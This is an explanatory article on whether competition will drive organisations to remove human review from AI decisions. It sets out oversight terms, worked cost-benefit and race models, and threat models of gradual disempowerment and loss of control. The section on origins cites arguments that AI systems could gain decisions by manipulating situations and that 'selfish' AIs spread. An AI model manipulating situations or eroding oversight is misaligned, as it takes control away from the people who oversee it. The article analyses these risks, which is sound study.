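# Competitive pressure to stop consulting humans in AI-driven decisions

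## The claim that competition will remove humans from AI decisions

Organisations increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make decisions as well as give advice. Many of these systems are agents, programs that can run code, send messages or move money through tools that a developer has connected. Whoever deploys an agent must decide which of its decisions a person should review before they take effect. Some people in the debate over AI governance argue that competition will eventually end such review. Consulting people takes staff and time, so they expect any firm, army or state that continues to do it to lose ground to rivals that have stopped. Eventually all of them would stop, including those that would have preferred to continue.

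The argument is a reply to a fairly common optimistic view of AI, which holds that people can hand over decisions a few at a time and stay in charge throughout, because a well-built system consults them whenever it is unsure what they want.

### The optimist position

Suppose a shop uses an AI system to draft answers to refund requests, and a clerk approves each one. After the clerk has changed almost nothing for some months, the shop lets the system pay refunds below 50 dollars by itself, and later those below 200. The system still stops at unclear cases, such as a receipt with two dates or a request that fits the written policy but looks like one the owner would refuse. The owner decides these cases, and the decisions guide later ones. On this account, the owner's intentions govern every refund, even as the owner sees fewer of them. If the system's record worsens, the shop lowers the limit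 again.

For this to work, the system has to recognise when a person's answer would change the outcome, and the organisation has to keep somebody with the time to answer. Developers already train systems to recognise such cases. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, a post on the effort to make AI systems do what people intend ("alignment"), says that in practice the field mainly aims for systems that try to do what their users tell them, rather than pursue a general idea of human good. Its author has become less confident that this is easy to achieve. In the constitution for its Claude models, the developer Anthropic tells Claude to ask for clarification where an instruction is ambiguous. The company also considers excessive caution a real drawback, so a model that asked about everything would fail the same standard.

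Some evidence suggests that AI systems ask humans for input more often when tasks get harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes data from about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. The researchers caution that it may not stop at the right moments. They also found that users gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

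These figures date from late 2025 and early 2026 and come from a company that sells agents. They fit the optimist picture reasonably well. They also bear on the rejoinder, since the users who switched off step-by-step approval seem to have done so out of trust and convenience, and nothing in the data suggests they were responding to competitors. A fall in approvals is therefore poor evidence of competitive pressure on its own. The interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) are consistent with this. Almost all the practitioners described human approval as today's default, and many expected to move to looser supervision as confidence grew. One, speaking of the energy industry, looked forward to seeing how to "incrementally release the human".

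Competition could remove humans from AI decisions even if the engineering works as well as optimists expect. The refund system might ask exactly the right questions at the right moments, but the shop may still switch the questions off, or stop paying anyone to answer them, if a competitor has done so and prospers. Better training of the system would not prevent this.

### Terms

Consultation means that an AI system, or the organisation running it, puts a decision to a person who can change it before it takes effect. The clerk who sees a proposed refund while the money is still in the shop's account has been consulted. An owner who gets a list of yesterday's payments has not. Writers on oversight usually describe a person's position relative to a "loop" of decision and action:

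- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. No refund goes out until the clerk clicks.
- With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the system. Refunds go out after a ten-minute delay, say, and the clerk can cancel any of them in that time.
- With the human out of the loop, no person does either.

Full autonomy means that the system decides and acts in a whole class of cases without asking a person beforehand, and no one can intervene in time. It can apply to some classes of cases and not others. For example, a shop can give the system full autonomy over refunds under 50 dollars and keep its clerk for everything else.

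Some authors also describe a position called "over the loop", in which a person sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this arrangement can handle a large volume of decisions but reveals harm to individuals late. By the definitions above, an owner who writes the refund policy and reads the monthly totals has given the AI full autonomy over individual refunds but still controls next month's policy. Much of the disagreement about AI and human control is about whether that is enough control.

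Selective consultation means asking a person only about cases flagged as uncertain, unusual or high-stakes. It costs much less than reviewing every case. If the shop receives 10,000 requests a week and each takes three minutes to review properly, reviewing them all takes 500 hours, the work of twelve or thirteen full-time clerks. If the system flags one request in twenty, the review takes 25 hours, which one part-time clerk can do.

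Now suppose the shop keeps a single full-time clerk and has her approve all 10,000. She has about fourteen seconds for each. This is nominal review, in which a person formally approves decisions but lacks the time, information or authority to change them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) suggests checking whether the person has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest what the system proposes. Frequent requests alone can make a reviewer fail this test. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many verification requests may start approving them by habit. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of military officers approving a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic of the target.

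An organisation can thus move from real human approval to nearly full autonomy without altering its organisation chart, and counts of "humans in the loop" will not show the change. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions its customers' agents took through tools had a human in the loop in some way. It is unclear how many of those humans read what they approved.

### The five premises

People who make the rejoinder tend to state it in a sentence or two. Set out in full, it needs five premises:

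1. Asking a person costs time and money.
2. The cost is large enough to decide who wins a contest between rivals.
3. Much of the harm from not asking falls on others, or comes late.
4. Nobody can bind the rivals to go on asking.
5. Steps towards autonomy accumulate, and organisations seldom reverse them.

Hardly anyone disputes that consulting humans takes time and money, but it is much less clear whether this determines which competitor wins. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that companies that maintain strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage, possibly to the point of becoming uncompetitive. This is a forecast about more capable systems, and the paper does not measure the effect in any industry. The prediction looks doubtful for a shop that has a part-time clerk approve refunds, because few customers choose a shop by whether a refund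 takes a minute or an afternoon, and the clerk's wage will not put the shop out of business. It is far more plausible where two sides are racing to act first and consulting a human would take longer than the race.

The premise about harm applies differently to the two kinds of mistake in the refund example. If the system pays a fraudster, the shop loses the money and soon finds out, but if it wrongly refuses an honest customer, the customer loses the money and the shop may never learn of the mistake. We should therefore expect competition to remove human review from refusals sooner than from large payments, even though the same clerk could check both.

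Kulveit and colleagues argue that rules requiring human oversight give up some of the value AI could produce, and that the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to evade them. Countries that accept the loss may also fall behind countries that do not. The worry has less force within a single jurisdiction, where a regulator can bind every competitor, than between armies, which have no such regulator above them. For example, a consumer agency could order every shop in the country to have a person review refusals, and as long as it enforced the order, no shop would lose to a domestic competitor by obeying.

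The claim that steps accumulate depends partly on people losing skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that extended use of AI wears down the abilities that overseers need. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms stop investing in people's abilities as soon as they expect to automate the task. A shop that wants its clerks back after two years would have to hire people who have never judged a doubtful receipt. Bringing clerks back would be expensive but possible, and a shop with mounting fraud losses would presumably pay for it.

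The conclusion requires all of these premises. If the shop immediately bore the full cost of its errors, it would gain by asking whenever a question prevented more damage than it cost, and a rival that never asked would be at a disadvantage. If an authority could bind every shop, all would have to employ the same kind of clerk, at about the same expense. And if organisations readily reversed their steps, consultation would rise and fall with losses and scandals, with no particular end point.

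### Less consultation, or none

The claim that competition will remove humans from AI decisions can mean that competition lowers the share of decisions that reach a person before they take effect, or that it lowers this share to zero everywhere. Evidence for the first, weaker claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the second.

The refund example shows how far the weaker conclusion is from the strong one. Cutting review from 500 hours to 25 removes 95% of the labour cost. The remaining review costs little, and if the system flags cases sensibly, it covers the questions most worth asking. The strong conclusion requires a rival to gain a decisive advantage by dropping those questions too. That could happen where delay is the main problem, because a single ten-minute question can lose a ten-second contest, however rarely the system asks one. Where the main expense is wages, it is hard to see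 why the last few questions should go. The claim that this will happen everywhere also requires all the premises to hold in retail, finance, weapons and AI development. If people remain employed but sign off on decisions they cannot check, that outcome still belongs with the strong conclusion.

### Origins and versions of the argument

The idea is older than current AI. Kulveit and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 listed a slow erosion of human potential or values through evolutionary development among the risks to humanity's future. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander described automated corporations that come to form self-sufficient sectors of the economy. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell gave a version in 2023 that is close to this rejoinder. In their scenario, institutions hand control to AI systems to work faster internally, and then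 prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because they close deals faster. This adds a pressure that the basic argument leaves out, since firms that still consult their staff are also slower to do business with.

Also in 2023, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside centred their account of an "AI race" on rivalry. They imagine commanders who have insisted for years on a human in the loop for major decisions, but who phase the human out because they fear a surprise attack that leaves no time to respond. The commanders would prefer that every side automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors tell a similar story about firms, and argue that the less constrained AI systems will be the ones that spread. They also recommend human oversight of important decisions, safety regulation and international coordination, so they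 presumably do not think the outcome is certain.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), where "x-risk" means existential risk, presents a version of the argument that does not depend on competition. It has five steps: AI systems become much better than people at making decisions; people give them most decisions wherever competence matters; the systems also gain decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulating situations; humans lose control of the future; and the future then goes badly by human standards. The systems may be superior because they think better, cost less or work faster. On this version, a shop with no competitors would drop its clerk once the system made better refund decisions than she did, so showing that competition is mild would not refute the argument. AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument, that people do not generally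 seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* covers more than consultation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. The paper treats this dependence as the more important reason, though it is hard to notice because it has never been absent. Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders.

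Once AI supplies the labor, the tax base and the means of force, that reason for attending to people weakens. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. It argues that neither the state nor the economy is likely to correct the other, because companies that gain from automation can spend the proceeds on influencing politics and public opinion. People might remain comfortable while their share of influence shrinks or, in the worse case, be unable to secure land, energy and food. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or seeking power.

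Pressure to drop human oversight is only one part of that thesis, so findings about whether humans are consulted test it only partly. A shop could keep a clerk deciding every refund while its customers lost the wages that made their goodwill valuable to it. It could also automate every refund in a country where people kept their incomes and votes.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios are technologically deterministic because they include feedback that reinforces the slide but leave out feedback that would check it, such as organised opposition, open conflict and changes of course. This is somewhat too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and reply that the pressures on the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. But their reply is also a forecast, and Jedlička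 is right that resistance altered the path of past technologies, which counts against taking the fifth premise for granted.

The main sceptics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They accept that a rule requiring a person to approve every action will, in most settings, either become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less safe alternative. But they deny that people will therefore lose control, because people can still monitor and audit AI systems and review doubtful cases, which they argue makes business sense. They exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

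## What asking a human costs, and how a rival changes the sum

An organisation has a reason to stop consulting people once its AI system rarely makes mistakes, even if it has no competitors. Competitors can give it another reason. Both reduce the number of decisions that people see, so it helps to work out the case without competitors first.

### One organisation and no rival

Consider a company whose AI system approves payments to suppliers. The system gets 1% of its approvals wrong, and a wrong payment loses $50,000. An accountant who looked at the papers first would catch 60% of the mistakes, and each check costs $55 in wages and delay. (The numbers here and in the worked examples below are illustrative.) The company gains from asking her when

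chance of an AI error × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss > cost of asking.

The left side is 0.01 × 0.6 × $50,000, or $300. This is the expected harm per payment, H, all of which the company bears here. It exceeds the $55 consultation cost, c, so the company should ask. If a better system cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the left side falls to $30, and the company saves money by letting payments go through unchecked. Asking breaks even at an error rate of about 0.18%.

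Better AI therefore ends some consultation even without competition, and a company that stops consulting people at that point is not making a mistake. But a company that trusts its system may also let it handle larger payments, and at an error rate of 0.1%, checking a $500,000 payment is again worth $300. People may then see fewer but more important decisions.

The catch rate is probably the least stable of these numbers. If the accountant gets so many requests that she catches only 10% of the mistakes, a check is worth $50 at the original error rate, and the company no longer gains from asking her. An overworked reviewer can seem useless even though more time or clearer evidence would make her worth the money. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies of overreliance, where people accept incorrect AI output. Participants checked more when checking took less effort or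 when the consequences of an error were more noticeable. Nearly all the evidence on oversight in that work predates agents that work through long tasks.

The rule also leaves out the correct decisions that reviewers overturn. If the accountant blocks 0.5% of the good payments, at $10,000 each in late fees and lost goodwill, that takes about $50 off the $300. The rule also doesn't count the improvements to the system that her corrections can bring. As Mitchell and colleagues note, developers can use people's interactions with a model to train it further, so an answer can be worth more than the mistake it prevents.

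How much a check costs depends on the kind of work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, contrasts systems that produce a score with general-purpose AI that does the analysis itself. An officer can judge whether a score makes sense in a wider context without redoing the calculation. But when the AI has done the whole analysis, a proper check may mean reading the whole file, in which case c approaches the cost of doing the work by hand. The paper concludes that the promised automation is achievable only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed. This seems right for a summary of a long case file but too strong as a general rule, because some work is far easier to check than to do. An accountant, for example, can check an invoice against an order in minutes.

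Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect verification to become the main constraint on what AI can usefully do. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time. They suggest that chat, images and short pieces of code spread first because people can verify them in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, the gap widens between what they can do and what people can afford to verify, and it becomes rational for each firm to deploy unverified systems. This prediction is theoretical and doesn't give the size of the gap in any industry.

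### Asking only about flagged cases

At the original error rate, 10 of every 1,000 payments are wrong. Suppose the system flags 50 of the 1,000 as doubtful, including 8 of the 10 that are wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 costs $55,000 and prevents $300,000 of losses on average. Reviewing only the flagged 50 costs $2,750 and prevents $240,000, which is 80% of the benefit for 5% of the cost.

Selective consultation can remain worthwhile even when AI becomes too accurate to justify reviewing every payment. When the error rate falls to 0.1%, checking a random payment is worth only $30. But if the flagged 5% of payments still contain 80% of the mistakes, checking one of them is worth $480, almost nine times what it costs. The argument that better AI makes reviewers uneconomic therefore applies mainly to routine approvals.

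Dropping the routine approvals is a closer decision than it looks. At the 1% error rate, the 950 unflagged payments contain two mistakes, so checking each payment is worth about $63, slightly more than the $55 it costs. A company with no rival would gain $7,750 by checking them all, but under competitive pressure it would give up these checks first and lose very little.

Advice to businesses already follows this pattern. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, recommends that outputs scoring below a set confidence threshold go to a person before anyone acts on them. The person should respond within a defined time, and the results should feed into the data for later tests.

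Selective consultation depends heavily on whether the AI flags the payments it gets wrong. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes the general problem as one in which a firm has a cheap AI signal of uneven and unknown reliability and must decide where to direct costly human checks. Its applications include content moderation and fraud review. A system will not flag the mistakes it makes confidently. If the 50 flagged payments contained only 2 of the 10 mistakes, checking each of the other 950 would be worth about $253 on average, and a company that never sampled them would not know. A sensible version of selective consultation therefore includes some random checks.

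### A reviewer who stops paying attention

The calculations so far treat the reviewer's catch rate as fixed, but people may try less hard when the AI is usually right. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer who must give the final say to either an employee or an AI. The AI finds the employer's best option with probability r. The employee learns what the options are worth with probability f, which rises with her effort, but she dislikes effort. If she has the final say and knows what the options are worth, she picks her own favourite, which is worth only a fraction m of the best option to the employer. The one without the final say tells the other what it has found, and the other uses this if it has found nothing itself.

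If the best option is worth 1, the employer can expect

- r + (1 − r)fm when the AI decides, and
- fm + (1 − f)r when the employee decides.

For any fixed f, the employer does at least as well with the AI in charge. The argument for putting the employee in charge is that she has less reason to find anything out if the AI will usually decide, and may "fall asleep at the wheel". With a simple quadratic cost of effort, f equals 1 − r under the AI's authority and 1 − rv under her own, where v is the value she places on the employer's best option relative to her favourite.

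Suppose m is 0.9 and v is 0.2. If the AI finds the best option half the time (r = 0.5), the employer gets 0.725 when the AI has the final say and 0.86 when the employee does. The employer should therefore leave the employee in charge, even though the AI is more closely aligned with the employer's interests. If r rises to 0.9, the figures become 0.909 and 0.90, and the AI should decide. Athey and colleagues show that the AI should have the final say whenever r is at least as large as m. Even then, the AI isn't fully autonomous, because it still takes the employee's suggestion whenever it finds nothing itself.

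For the payments company, the value of a check may therefore fall faster than the error rate. If halving the error rate to 0.5% also makes the accountant half as watchful, the value of a check drops from $300 to $75. The company could pay her more to stay alert, but a 2025 working paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that motivating effective oversight becomes prohibitively expensive as AI gets more reliable (cited in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, *The AI Layoff Trap*, 2026).

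Athey and colleagues also find that an employer may do better with an AI that is less reliable than the best it could have, because the employee then works harder. Their model doesn't include competitors, and an employer that had a rival might worry about holding its AI back if the rival did not.

### Two firms

Suppose two firms split a market worth 100. Consulting people costs a firm c. A firm that skips consultation while its rival continues takes a from the rival. Skipping also causes harm H, of which the skipping firm bears the share s and outsiders bear the rest. Each firm's profit then depends on what both do:

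| | Rival consults | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm consults | 50 − c | 50 − a − c |
| Firm skips | 50 + a − sH | 50 − sH |

Whatever the rival does, a firm that skips gains a + c and loses sH. If the rival consults, a is business won from it; if the rival skips, a is business that the firm avoids losing. There are three cases:

- If sH > a + c, each firm consults unprompted, because it would lose more from its own errors than it could gain.
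- If c < sH < a + c, both skip, though both would prefer that both consult.
- If sH < c, neither firm wants consultation, even if its rival would agree to it.

If a = 8, c = 2, H = 20 and s = 0.3, a firm bears 6 of the harm it causes. While both firms consult, each earns 48. If one stops, it earns 50 + 8 − 6 = 52 and the other falls to 40. The other can recover to 44 by stopping too. Both then earn 44 instead of 48, and neither can earn more by changing course alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. People outside the firms suffer 28 of harm in total, while the firms together lose 8.

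With the same a, c and H, the outcome depends on s, the share of the harm that falls on the firm. If s is above 50%, each firm consults voluntarily. Between 10% and 50%, they are in the trap. Below 10%, both prefer to skip. At 5%, mutual skipping earns each firm 49 instead of 48, saving it 2 in consultation costs while outsiders lose 19 per firm. Neither firm would want an agreement to consult, but outsiders could still change the result through fines or through liability that raises s. If H were below c, consultation would cost more than all the harm it prevented, and even outsiders would have little reason to insist on it.

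The trap operates over a range of sH values whose width is a. If a is zero, each firm asks a human when sH exceeds c, as it would without a rival. The claim that competition removes humans from decisions therefore depends heavily on how much business a firm can take by not asking.

Selective consultation changes the game if a comes from lower costs. With the proportions from the payments example, c falls from 2 to 0.1 and the preventable harm falls from 20 to 16, of which the firm bears 4.8. If a shrinks in the same proportion as c, to 0.4, both firms will ask about the flagged cases unprompted, because 4.8 far exceeds the 0.5 total of a and c. But if a comes from speed and the flagged cases include the decisive contests, a might stay at 8 however few questions the firm asks, and both firms would still skip.

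Cheaper AI can also increase the share of its costs that a firm saves by dropping human review. Suppose a bookkeeping firm pays a person $145 to prepare a payment file and a colleague $55 to check it. Dropping the check cuts the firm's costs by about a quarter. Once an AI system prepares the file for $1, dropping the check cuts costs from $56 to $1. This gives some support to Catalini and colleagues' prediction that firms will deploy unverified systems, since human review could become nearly the whole price of a service. If the firm checks one file in twenty, however, the average cost is $3.75, and a rival that skips the check can undercut it by only $2.75. Customers with $50,000 at risk may well prefer to pay the extra $2.75.

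Catalini and colleagues think verification could become a company's most defensible advantage, as output gets cheap and customers look for results that somebody will take responsibility for. In the two-firm game, a would then be negative. If a firm lost 3 in business by skipping the consultation, it would consult at a cost of 2 even if it bore none of the harm. This requires customers to be able to tell which firm checks its work, and they often cannot.

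### Published models of races

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early formal model of this kind for AI developers themselves. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

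Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety slightly gains a chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only made its own project more dangerous. These effects balance when

safety = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at a safety of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. Five teams settle at 0.2, for an 80% chance. If enmity between the two teams halves, they take every precaution.

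Information increases the risk of disaster in this model. With two teams and the same μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if the teams know their own capabilities. More teams generally increase the risk too, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more rivals.

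In the two-firm game, making firms bear more of the harm they cause discourages them from taking risks, but this may not be enough if losing to a rival would be just as bad. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues model, a disaster wipes out everything the winning team hoped to gain, yet teams still take risks because losing the race may be as bad for them as a disaster. The same happens in the two-firm game when a is large enough. With H = 20 and c = 2, two firms that bear all the harm they cause will both skip if a exceeds 18. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a wartime example, in which leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but are certain to lose the war if the enemy uses such weapons and they do not. They may take the risk even though they would be among the victims if they lost control.

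However, a race with a single prize and a risk of disaster for everyone is an unusual form of competition. Most firms that come second in a quarter stay in business, and the customers they lost can return.

*The AI Layoff Trap* examines a case closer to ordinary business, but the harm it studies is lost demand, not error. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider firms that replace workers with AI that does the tasks perfectly well. Displaced workers spend less, which lowers every firm's revenue in the sector. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving but bears only 1/N of the lost demand, where N is the number of firms.

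Suppose a task costs $100 in wages when a worker does it and $30 when AI does. Workers spend half their income on the sector's products, and those who are replaced recover 30% of their lost pay. Automating the task saves the firm $70 but reduces demand for the sector's products by $35. If the sector has seven firms, the firm that automates loses $5 of this demand and its rivals lose $30. Each firm therefore automates more than would maximise their combined profits. In the paper's example, which uses these proportions with a very large number of firms, they automate at twice the rate that would maximise those profits. A monopolist would automate at the profit-maximising rate because it would bear the whole $35 loss itself.

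If automation has no integration costs and removes more demand than it saves in wages, firms face a prisoner's dilemma like the one above, in which every firm automates completely and all earn less. More capable AI increases this excess automation. Each firm expects to win customers by automating more than its rivals, but the gains cancel when all of them do so, much as the term *a* disappears from both firms' profits when both skip consultation.

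The fraction 1/N plays the same role as the borne share s, but the two models concern different decisions. A sector could automate nearly all its work and still have people review the doubtful cases, and the wages of those few reviewers would hardly affect demand. The paper therefore supports the broader worry about people losing their economic importance more than the claim that nobody will be consulted. Its result also depends on workers failing to find comparable jobs. If they ended up better paid than before, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the effect may be too small to detect if new jobs keep pace, and they present it as a structural vulnerability, not a present crisis.

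### Selection without calculation

Managers in these models work out what is in their interest, but Hendrycks's main argument does not require this. Skipping human consultation will spread if the organisations and systems that do it grow faster or attract more imitators, even if nobody compares the gains with the losses.

The paper is mainly about which AI systems will become common. Hendrycks expects them to be "selfish", meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. In his scenario, people check AI output carefully at first, but companies remove the checks "in the name of efficiency" after months or years without a correction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and counts it as selfish behaviour when AIs help people build more intelligent systems that are harder to interpret. Reviewers would also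 catch a smaller share of such systems' errors.

Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated for natural selection. Applied to consultation, they are as follows:

- Variation: firms and AI systems differ in how often they ask.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones, because firms keep their routines and developers build on existing models.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

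The first two conditions are easy to grant. Hendrycks argues that once all three hold, natural selection is assured and only its intensity is open. He expects it to be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if economic or international competition is fierce. But the direction of selection is also open. Selection removes consultation only if asking humans less makes a firm grow faster, and a firm that loses more from errors than it saves by not asking will shrink.

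Selection can still favour firms that stop consulting humans, even when stopping lowers their own profit. If s rises to 0.6 in the two-firm game, a firm bears 12 of the harm it causes. A firm that stops consulting then sees its profit fall from 48 to 46, so a sensible manager would continue. But its rival's profit falls to 40. If growth follows profit, the reckless firm gains on the careful one. This happens only where the reckless firm's gain comes mostly at the expense of one competitor. In a market with hundreds of firms, each of the others would lose very little, and the reckless firm would fall behind.

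Selection works faster when the difference in growth rates is larger. If firms that skip asking a human grow faster than the rest by a rate g per year, compounded continuously, the ratio of their market share to everyone else's is multiplied by e^(gt) over t years. To go from 1% of the market to 50%, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/g years. That is about 230 years if g is 2%, 23 years if it is 20%, and 4.6 years if it is 100%.

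An advantage of 2% is therefore almost irrelevant on the timescale of AI policy. If firms that skip consulting humans lose a fifth of their business to one scandal a decade, they lose slightly more than they gained in the other years. An advantage of 100% would leave governments very little time to respond. The strength of the argument depends on the size of the advantage, which Hendrycks does not estimate.

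Hendrycks would probably reply that the number of generations matters, not the number of years, and that AI systems could go through many generations in a human lifetime. That is a fair point about software that copies and modifies itself, but it applies less well to a hospital or an insurer, which cannot double its patients or policyholders just because its software has improved. A practice is more likely to spread quickly among firms through imitation. A thousand companies could switch off human approvals in a month if a competitor seemed to profit from doing so, without any of them gaining market share. They could also switch approvals back on, at least while they still employed people who could review the decisions. Hendrycks thinks coordination between companies and between countries could stop the process, though he says it would have to be unprecedented.

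### What the models leave out

All of these models assume that firms know what they stand to gain and lose. In practice a manager has to guess the value of a, and an overestimate can produce the trap where none existed. Suppose the true value of a in the two-firm game is 2, with s back at 0.3. Each firm bears 6 of harm and could gain only 4 by skipping, so both should consult. If both believe that a is 8, both will skip, and neither will find out what would have happened if it had kept consulting. A widespread belief that firms can't compete if they keep human review could therefore help cause its removal.

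The two-firm game also assumes that a firm's accidents harm only that firm and its own victims. But a serious error by one airline or bank can make customers distrust the others. If each firm that skipped asking a human also reduced its rival's earnings by 3 through lost trust, both would earn 41 instead of 44 when both skipped. Neither would have more reason to stop, because the loss each caused would fall on the other. Shared reputations do, however, give an industry a stronger interest in common rules.

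The game also ignores that firms compete more than once. Repeated play can support agreements that a single round cannot, because a firm that stops asking humans may expect its rival to do the same next year.

Finally, c may depend on what a firm did before. Suppose each firm bears 6 of harm, a is normally 3 and c is 2, so both consult. A price war raises a to 5 for a year, and both dismiss their reviewers. When the war ends, a returns to 3, but c is now 4 because the firms would have to hire and train new reviewers, which leaves them in the trap. Each would earn 46 if both resumed consulting, against 44 if neither does, but a firm that resumed alone would earn 43. Catalini and colleagues expect capable reviewers to become scarce across whole professions, because AI takes over the junior work that used to teach people enough to check AI's output.

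## How partial delegation can turn into full autonomy

A firm that has let its reviewers go may find it too expensive to rehire them. More generally, the fifth premise is that steps towards autonomy accumulate and organisations seldom reverse them. This premise needs its own support, because an organisation can drop one kind of check without committing itself to dropping the next.

### From approval to audit

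The payments company in the earlier example has one accountant and 1,000 payments a week. At the start, she must approve each payment before any money leaves, and she can correct the amount or the payee, or refuse the payment. If she falls ill, payments are delayed.

The company is likely to move to batches once a backlog builds up and she has changed almost nothing for months. She then approves a file of 100 payments with one click. She can still object to a single payment, but that may hold up the whole file. Suppose it costs $100 to delay one payment and $2,000 to delay the file. With $50,000 at stake, it used to be worth stopping a payment if she saw a 0.2% chance that it was wrong. Now she needs to see a 4% chance, so she will keep smaller doubts to herself even though her formal authority hasn't changed.

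Next, the company asks her only about exceptions, the payments that the system flags. It may do this because volume has grown, or because it finds that nearly all her objections concerned a few kinds of payment. She keeps full power over the flagged payments but no longer sees ordinary ones, so she loses some of her sense of what a normal payment looks like. Someone else also decides which payments reach her. If volume rises to 10,000 a week and the system still flags 5%, she has 500 cases to review instead of 50. The company can hire more people or raise the threshold for flagging until she is back to 50. If it raises the threshold, she sees 0.5% of payments, and the company can still describe its procedure as human review of exceptions.

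Under monitoring, each payment goes out after ten minutes unless the accountant cancels it. This becomes attractive when waiting for her answers holds up the work, especially if an agent takes many small steps. Anthropic found signs of this among customers who build agents on its models. Humans had some involvement in 87% of the actions agents took in the simplest tasks, but only 67% in highly complex ones. The company suggests this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. The accountant can still stop any payment, or the whole system, but payments no longer need her approval, so if she falls ill, they all go out. She can also check a smaller share of them as volume grows. With 1,000 payments in a 40-hour week, about four are waiting at any moment. With 100,000, there are more than 400, too many for anyone to read in ten minutes.

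The last stage is audit. If suppliers expect their money instantly, the company has a reason to drop the delay too. The accountant then samples last month's payments, and she can change next month's rules or ask for money back. The system has full autonomy over individual payments. How much this matters depends on whether the company can undo mistakes and how soon it finds them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so audit may be enough for much of what agents do today. It works less well for rare mistakes that keep happening. If 1% of the 4,000 payments made in four weeks are wrong, a random sample of 80 has about a 45% chance of missing all 40 errors. If it does, the errors continue for another month.

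Organisations can skip stages of delegation, and competition, or the belief in it, may hurry them. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The question was about investment, however, and executives who buy AI in a hurry may still keep people to check it.

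### What makes a step hard to undo

A faster process attracts more work. Checking every payment cost the company $55,000 a week when it had 1,000 of them. Suppose automatic approval lets it take on many small customers, and volume reaches 10,000. Full review would now cost $550,000 a week, which the company's prices no longer cover. But reviewing a flagged 5% would cost only $27,500, so growth makes full approval much harder to restore than selective consultation.

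People also lose the skill to judge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this enfeeblement, meaning that humans come to depend on AI for mental work they used to do themselves, and argues that competitive pressure makes it more likely and more severe. The paper doesn't estimate how fast a reviewer's judgement declines, but staff turnover is easier to quantify. The Swedish payments company Klarna relies on about 20% of its employees leaving each year without being replaced, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. At that rate, a team of reviewers would lose half its members in about three years, and those who remained might have had little practice.

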